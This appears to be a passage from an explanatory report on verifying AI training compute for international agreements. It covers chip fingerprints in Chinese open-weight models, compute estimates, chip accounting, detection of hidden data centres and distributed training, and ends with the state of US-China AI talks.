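| Model | Nvidia H100 (132 units) | Nvidia B300 (148 units) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Reproduced all 57,344 surviving values | No match |
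| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No match | Reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit |

Of the other 24 rows of V4-Flash, 16 correlated strongly with the B300's output, and training had partly changed the remaining 8. The matches disappeared when the seed was raised or lowered by one. This is strong evidence, because each chip reproduced one model and failed on the other with the same software and seed. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows that DePue tested from Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

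The six models fall into two groups:

| Processing units | Compatible chips | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 148 | B200 or B300 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 |
| 152 | GB200 or GB300 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) |

The six models with traces of Blackwell chips don't represent six separate training runs, since Moonshot made K3.1-Pro by further training K3. Earlier models from the same four companies match Hopper chips. So do the latest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026).

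DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026) quotes the result: "In every case, our method agrees with the public announcement." That is encouraging, but 24 matches out of 24 are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence. Agreement is also easier because the method identifies groups of chips, such as the H100 SXM (the standard server version), H800 and H200, which all leave the same pattern.

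### Who has checked the result

DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had independently checked his findings, but he didn't name them. Both companies compete with the developers he examined, and without names or written reviews, an outsider can't tell what the researchers checked.

Soha also cites a New Runtime analysis from 14 November, two days after the report, which found that the public code covered only five sets of weights and left out DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. At that point, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs. Kasanmascheff reports instead that DePue offers the scripts and test outputs to reviewers on request, so it is unclear how much is openly available.

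Repeating the main test should cost little compared with an on-site inspection. A sceptic needs the scripts, the public weights, and short rentals of an H100 and a B300. Until someone does this and publishes the result, the only evidence for the physical matches is one group's report.

### From the starting values to the training run

The pattern identifies the chip that created the starting values, but creating them is a tiny part of the work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. Even at a hundred operations per parameter, setting their starting values takes 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, about one sixty-billionth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. A developer could create the starting values on one cluster and train the model on another.

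Most developers have no reason to do that, so a match still makes it more likely that the developer trained the model on the same type of chip. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes DePue's group as writing that the fingerprint "supports, without proving," this inference. Several headlines omitted this qualification and reported that the companies had trained the models on Blackwell chips.

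The distinction matters for DeepSeek-V4, because accounts of its training conflict. AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves* (2026) claims that DeepSeek trained it on Huawei Ascend 950 and Cambricon chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) cites Chinese reporting that DeepSeek had been moving its training software from Nvidia to Ascend, which delayed the release, but concludes that the model probably still relied on Nvidia GPUs. DePue's result fits ChinaTalk's account better. It is hard to reconcile with training on Chinese chips from the start, but it doesn't rule out heavy use of Ascend chips later in training.

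A model can also inherit the pattern from the earlier model it was built on. *SLAI T-Rex* described post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on an Ascend cluster, and the resulting model would probably still match a GB200 or GB300. One model can contain two patterns. According to Financial Express, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code has mostly Hopper-era weights, but a small part matches a B200 or B300. Moonshot may have added that part later, on newer chips.

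AMD's MI300X can produce the same layout as Blackwell. It normally has 304 processing units, but DePue got the matching layout by running one with only 148 or 152 of them active. He could rule out AMD for V4-Flash because AMD and Nvidia chips compute some values slightly differently. Of 377 surviving values on which the two differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He considers AMD very unlikely for the other five models, since the chips would have had to be configured in the same unusual way throughout the cluster.

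The method works only if the weights are open and some of their starting values have survived. If the developer generated those values on a CPU, there is no GPU pattern to find. DePue found none in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, possibly for this reason, but DeepSeek may also have removed the pattern. In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was expected to remove traces of American chips from its next model before release, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. An inspector who finds no pattern therefore learns nothing about which chip was used.

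Even a perfect match doesn't show where the chip was, who owned it or how the developer got access to it. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, Fernholz points out that the chips could have been in a data centre outside China, so the weights alone can't establish a breach of US export rules.

### Whether Ascend chips and TPUs leave a trace

This method works on another chip only if the software arranges the random numbers according to the hardware. That depends on the framework as much as on the chip.

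Many developers program Google's TPUs with JAX, a framework also made by Google. By default, JAX calculates each random number from a key and the number's position in the array, regardless of how many processing units are used. The same key should therefore give the same starting values on a TPU and on a GPU. An inspector might still be able to recover the key, but the key wouldn't identify the chip.

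The pattern is harder to predict for Ascend chips because Huawei's PyTorch adapter has its own routines for generating random numbers. If those routines split the work according to the number of cores, the pattern could be more useful than it is for Nvidia chips. The surviving values might then show whether an Ascend 910B has 20 or 24 cores, which can't be determined from the product name.

This remains a conjecture, because all the physical tests described in press accounts of DePue's report used Nvidia and AMD chips. GLM-Image would be a good first test, because Zhipu has published the model and says it used only Ascend servers to train it. There may not be many others. Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese developers often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely pre-train large ones on them. A researcher would also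 need an Ascend chip to confirm a match, as DePue did with the B300. Until then, the method can't identify the chips used to train LongCat-2.0. At most, it could contradict Meituan's account if the weights contained an Nvidia pattern.

### What the chip's identity adds to a compute estimate

The pattern in the weights helps with only one of the four terms in the hardware formula, the chip's peak, but an error in that term can be large. Suppose the developer of the 10,000-chip run declared a chip with a peak of 400 trillion FLOP/s, but the starting values inferred from its published model match a B300, whose 16-bit peak is about 2,250 trillion. With the same number of chips, days and 40% utilisation, the estimate would rise from 8.3 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far above the EU's threshold. The mismatch wouldn't prove the higher figure, but the developer would have to explain the discrepancy.

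The method can also distinguish some versions of the same chip. The slower plug-in version of the H100 has 114 processing units instead of 132, so it should leave a different pattern. The B200 and B300 leave the same pattern, but the B300 is faster in 4 bits, so the inspector would need another way to tell them apart if the developer trained in 4 bits.

DePue's report also estimates how many Blackwell chips the developers used. Press accounts of these estimates vary, partly because they describe different models. Kasanmascheff gives 1,000 to 1,500 chips for V4-Flash over six to eight weeks, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* gives 4,500 for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 12,000 for the five largest runs together. But the wider range for V4-Flash alone spans a factor of 18, and The Vanguard USA reports that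 the authors are not confident in their counts.

An inspector shouldn't use these counts to check a declaration, because DePue calculated them from the model's size and the amount of training data, not from the pattern in the weights. DePue also assumed that the chips ran at 35% of their rated speed. Different combinations of chip count and training time can give the same compute. At 35% utilisation in 16 bits, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2,450 Blackwell chips for 60 days or 4,900 for 30. Putting either pair back into the hardware formula only returns the 10²⁵ FLOP that the calculation started with.

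### Estimating compute from performance

A model's performance is evidence of its training compute whatever chip did the work. An inspector can also measure it when the developer keeps the weights private, as long as the model answers questions from outside. Scaling laws often take this form:

L = E + k / Cᵃ

L is the model's prediction error on a test text, and C is its training compute. E is the error that would remain however much compute the developer used. Researchers find k and a by fitting the formula to models whose compute they know. Solving for C gives:

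C = (k / (L − E))^(1/a)

The exponent a is small, so 1/a is large, and a small change in the measured error produces a large change in the estimated compute. Suppose a is 0.15, E is 1.70 and the measured error is 1.90. If a slightly different test text had given 1.91, the estimate would be 28% lower. This half-percent change in the measured error would use up nearly all of the Commission's 30% margin.

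The inspector often can't measure L in a comparable way, because developers divide text into tokens differently and many don't reveal the probabilities their models assign. Benchmark scores are easier to obtain. The inspector can look for an older model with the same scores and known compute, but has to correct for improvements in algorithms since that model was trained.

Nobody knows the size of that correction well. One estimate from December 2025 is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about sixfold a year, with a range from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. Suppose a new model matches one that a developer trained a year earlier with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

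| Assumed improvement in a year | Estimated compute of the new model (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2.5-fold (a doubling every nine months) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 50-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

The central estimate equals the EU's threshold, and the range runs from about an eighth of the threshold to six times it. A more recent comparison model would need a smaller correction. To keep this error below 30% across the whole range, the comparison model could be no more than about six weeks old. Few models with well-documented compute are that recent, and two developers working at the same time can differ in skill by more than that margin.

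The inspector's estimate can also be wrong because of how the developer trained the model. If the model learned from the outputs of a stronger one, its scores partly reflect the stronger model's training, which the Commission doesn't count, so the estimate will be too high. This is a particular concern with Chinese models, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all complained that Chinese start-ups distil their models, as The Decoder notes. Post-training can also make the estimate too high, because it can raise scores a lot with little extra compute. If a developer instead trains a small model on far more data than is compute-optimal under scaling laws, to make it cheaper to run, an inspector who relies on its scores will underestimate the compute and could miss a run above the threshold.

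A model's performance can still reveal that its developer has greatly understated the training compute. If a developer declares 10²³ FLOP for a model that matches a year-old one trained with 10²⁵, the developer's methods would have to be a hundred times as efficient. Even with a 50-fold improvement, the model should have needed twice the declared figure. Distillation might explain the remaining gap, and the Commission could ask the developer which teacher model it used and how many tokens it trained on.

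## Looking for undeclared runs

A developer that hides a training run gives the verifier no figures or published model to check. The verifier has to start from the chips, because nobody can train a large model without thousands of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates accounting for what known data centres did from making sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips. On-site devices can help only with the first task, because somebody has to find a site before devices can be installed there.

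Suppose a state hides 100,000 chips that each achieve 67 trillion FLOP/s, the speed implied by Meituan's figures for LongCat-2.0. Together they perform 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so they would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 17 days and California's 10²⁶ in about 173 days. A verifier has to notice the missing chips within half a year to rule out a run above California's threshold.

### Balancing the books

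Chip accounting works like a stock check in a warehouse:

missing chips = initial stock + production + imports − exports − scrapped chips − declared chips

For example, a country starts with 400,000 chips, makes 500,000, imports 100,000, exports 50,000 and scraps 20,000. It should have 930,000. If it declares 830,000, 100,000 are missing. But if the production figure is uncertain by 20% and the initial stock by 15%, and the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is about 117,000 chips, so counting errors could explain the whole gap.

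The method works best if inspectors follow each chip from the start. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe a scheme that tracks every new AI chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre. They think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. In the worst case, governments could halt production at any factory they couldn't track.

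After installation, inspectors have to make sure the chips stay where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests physical counts and security cameras, which inspectors could use immediately, or chips that confirm their own location. To check a chip's location, servers at known places send it a message and time its signed reply. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away, since no signal travels faster than light. However, someone who extracted the chip's secret key could reply from another place. As with signed logs, only the chip's maker could build in this feature.

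Existing chips are harder to trace than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as in the example's hidden cluster.

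Ownership records also don't show who uses a chip. ChinaTalk reports that American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that would be 250,000 chips. An inspector with all of Nvidia's invoices could trace the chips to Megaspeed but wouldn't know whose models they trained.

### Counting chips that a country makes for itself

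An inspector can compare records from the foreign foundries, memory makers and exporters that supply Nvidia's chips. When a Chinese foundry makes a chip for Huawei and a Chinese company installs it, every record may be in China, the country under inspection.

Inspectors with access to the foundry would still have to trust its figure for the share of dies that work. If the foundry processed 25,000 wafers with 60 dies each and reported that 60% of the dies worked when 74% did, its records would omit enough working dies for 105,000 two-die chips. Inspectors could check the reported figure by examining the rejected dies.

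Memory supply is another check, since a factory can't finish more accelerators than it has memory for. But IFP's *The H20 Problem* says that Huawei stockpiled dies and high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect, so production records from this year would miss chips assembled from that stock. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* says that Huawei is also investing in its own memory designs, which would remove foreign suppliers' records as a source of evidence.

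Public figures for Huawei's output are too rough for this kind of accounting. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of Ascend 910C chips, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each has 384 cards, like the cluster in *HyperParallel-FSDP*, that comes to about 384,000 cards. The super-node count is Huawei's own claim, not an independent estimate, and covers only one chip model. IFP estimates that TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese companies' AI work, enough for 1.5 million two-die chips if all were suitable. That estimate covers several companies and excludes everything Chinese foundries made.

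ChinaTalk's model instead estimates compute for the whole country. As of November 2026, it estimates that capacity rented abroad makes up roughly a fifth of China's supply. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the rented share is a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's illustrative figure. If the whole rented pool is about the same size, as ChinaTalk's other comparisons suggest, China's total would be about 6 million H100-equivalents. In April, ChinaTalk had estimated the rented share at more than a third. Part of the drop since then comes from a new model, though some of it may be real.

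The size of error that could hide 100,000 chips depends on the estimate:

| Estimate | Size | Error that would hide 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C cards, from Huawei's claim | 384,000 | 26% |
| Two-die chips from TSMC's dies | 1.5 million | 7% |
| China's total compute, implied by ChinaTalk | 6 million H100-equivalents | 1.3% |

The last row assumes a peak of 800 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which makes 100,000 chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. Estimates of total national compute have errors much larger than 1%, so an inspector couldn't use them to tell whether the hidden cluster existed and would need serial numbers and factory records.

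Rented chips complicate the count further, because they are in one country and under another's control. About 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk mentions a reported deal for Oracle to lease 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent, which Oracle cancelled in early November after American officials objected. An agreement that counted only chips inside China would have missed those chips.

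### Finding the buildings

If chips are missing, the verifier has to look for the place where they are running. A large data centre needs a grid connection, permits, construction workers and equipment to remove heat, and each leaves evidence. Cooling is the most useful sign from above:

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Detection if nobody hides the site |
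|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | No distinctive sign |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10,000-chip cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have cooling towers. They report that in the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger ones.

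The 10 MW limit rests mainly on a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge relying on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, which distinguishes it in electricity records from most commercial buildings, but not from cryptocurrency mines and some factories. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to check one by one, but an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this is too little to reveal a secret site.

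A state that relies on inefficient chips needs more power and cooling for the same training run, so its sites are easier to see. The cluster in the 10,000-chip run, for example, draws 10 MW but provides only as much compute as about 4,000 H100s. This advantage for the verifier shrinks as domestic chips improve.

Epoch has used satellite images, permits and company documents to catalogue facilities with about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, though it looked only for the largest facilities. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that many sites below 100 MW "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". Epoch estimates a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans, but TechSpot reports that the result can be off by a factor of two depending on fan speed. So an image could reveal a building without showing whether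 it holds 10,000 chips or 20,000, and it can't show who is using them. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends satellite images as one method among several.

### When a state hides the site

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to conceal the building. Koopmanschap and Barten say a verifier can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to hide.

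An extreme way to hide a training run would be to put the data center on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train on 100,000 H100-equivalents under water. The cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, which a submarine cable can carry, and the sea would cool it. Heat sensors would probably not find it outside shallow, calm water.

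Maintenance is the main obstacle to hiding a training run in sealed capsules on the seabed. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians on land can reseat a cable or clean a connector, but they would have to raise a sealed capsule from the seabed to open it. A state could install spare chips and links instead, but this would take a lot of money and time.

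Teague and colleagues find that building an undersea data centre would be easier to detect than running one. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables a data centre needs, and commercial ships carry trackable transponders. The researchers consider underground sites or data centres disguised as factories more likely. Construction is probably easier to detect on land too, since a state has to excavate, connect power and deliver equipment before it can start a run. A verifier could look for this work in archived satellite images even if the finished site is hidden.

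People who know about a hidden cluster can also expose it. A hidden site on land with 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour, so it needs a sizeable staff, as well as builders and suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. States could start using them without new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

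### Exempting small clusters

No inspectorate could monitor every computer, so proposed agreements exempt some. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two exemptions. An agreement can define which chips count as AI chips, for instance by using the performance limits in US export law, and exempt all others. It can also exempt data centres with few AI chips, once inspectors have confirmed the number.

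An exemption by chip type depends on specifications that outsiders may be unable to test if the chip is a domestic design. It could also become outdated if developers learned to train large models on gaming chips. The weakness of an exemption by number is that the limits in current proposals are far below what a satellite can find. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would monitor clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would regulate computing from 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. All three limits are at least ten times smaller than the 10,000 H100-equivalents that remain mostly detectable, so they can work only if chip tracking works.

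The exemption also rests on the assumption that a small cluster can do only a little training. At 40% utilisation, 17 clusters of 1,000 H100s are together as fast as the 100,000 hidden chips in the example. Twelve clusters of 15 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit on training runs in the institute's treaty, in about 163 days if linking them caused no loss of speed. An agreement can count linked clusters as one, as the Commerce Department's November rule does with linked data centres, but the inspector then has to find the link.

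### Training across several sites

In ordinary training, the chips combine their updates after every step, so they need fast connections. Distributed training lets groups of chips in different places work on the same model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a run on 100,000 H100s split across 20 sites of 5,000 each. The report argues that a state determined to break an agreement would still pay for the run if splitting it made it 30% more expensive.

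Developers already train across sites when they have good networks. Google trained the first version of Gemini Ultra on its own TPUs in several data centres, using groups of 4,096 chips. A public estimate of 12 to 19 groups implies between 49,000 and 78,000 TPUs. Google said its network was fast enough to keep all the groups synchronised. That run is several years old, and it used Google's own high-capacity links between openly operated sites. The report's evidence for training over slow connections dates from 2024 and came mostly from small research models.

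The main counter-argument is the time communication takes. An update is as large as the model, which means 3.2 terabytes for a model the size of LongCat-2.0. Sending it over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes 256 seconds. The hidden chips in the example could process a batch of 50 million tokens for such a model in about two seconds, so if they exchanged updates after every batch, they would spend more than 99% of the time waiting.

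Developers can reduce this delay by letting each site train on its own between exchanges of results. If the sites exchanged results every 500 batches, the chips would compute for about 18 minutes and then wait for just over four minutes. A run that would otherwise take 173 days would take about 214. This is a best case, because an exchange among 20 sites needs more than one transfer, and models may learn less from each operation when the sites combine their work less often. Still, the estimate suggests that communication is more likely to slow a covert run than to prevent it. The delay is also shorter for models with fewer total parameters. A dense model with 48 billion parameters would need less than eight seconds per transfer.

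Limiting the connections could restore some of the exemption's value. Inspectors would allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips, and a link to the outside that is fast enough to send text answers to users but too slow for training updates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this promising because it requires little new technology and no access to the developer's code. However, it would cover only the chips that inspectors know about, it would block some legitimate work, such as generating video, and the limits would have to change as training methods improved.

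### Could such checks support a US-China agreement?

Supporters of an agreement argue that several imperfect methods can reinforce one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that states could eventually be confident in each other's compliance if research solves a long list of problems with the technical layers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors working alongside staff would make a secret run about as hard to hide as an unauthorised take-off from an airport. That is plausible for data centres that have inspectors, but it assumes the inspectors know about every data centre.

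Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* makes the political case that verification would let both countries slow development without trusting each other. Some researchers from the two countries are already working on verification together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and call for more testing before governments settle on any.

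Sceptics doubt the politics more than the technology. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicted that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommended a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. That pressure may make verification harder, because the controls give Chinese developers a reason to conceal foreign chips and encourage a domestic supply chain that foreign inspectors can't see into.

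The technical evidence also partly supports the sceptics. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits fall, and they didn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. An agreement that only restricted runs of 10²⁷ FLOP would be easier to verify, since the 100,000 hidden chips would need almost five years to complete one. The same chips could break a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days.

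Carnegie Endowment (2026) points to a more modest option, in which each country develops its own tests and safeguards and shares what it learns. A country could then keep its data centres closed, but it would not find out what the other was training.

### What the two governments have agreed

The official talks between the US and China are closer to this modest option. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces them to the May 2026 Beijing summit and warns that disputes over access and verification could derail them. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of that discussion.

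After a summit later that month, the governments agreed to set up an incident channel and continue talking. McGuire says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that these limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The channel was still not operational by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent said the next talks would cover warnings about safety problems and ways of testing advanced systems. Sharing test methods could help both countries assess finished models, but neither would learn from them how many chips the other has.

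Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen a few days later. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* describes the main AI result as an understanding that no major military operation should start without a person involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how this would work. The announced results include no limit on training compute, no exchange of chip counts and no data centre inspections.
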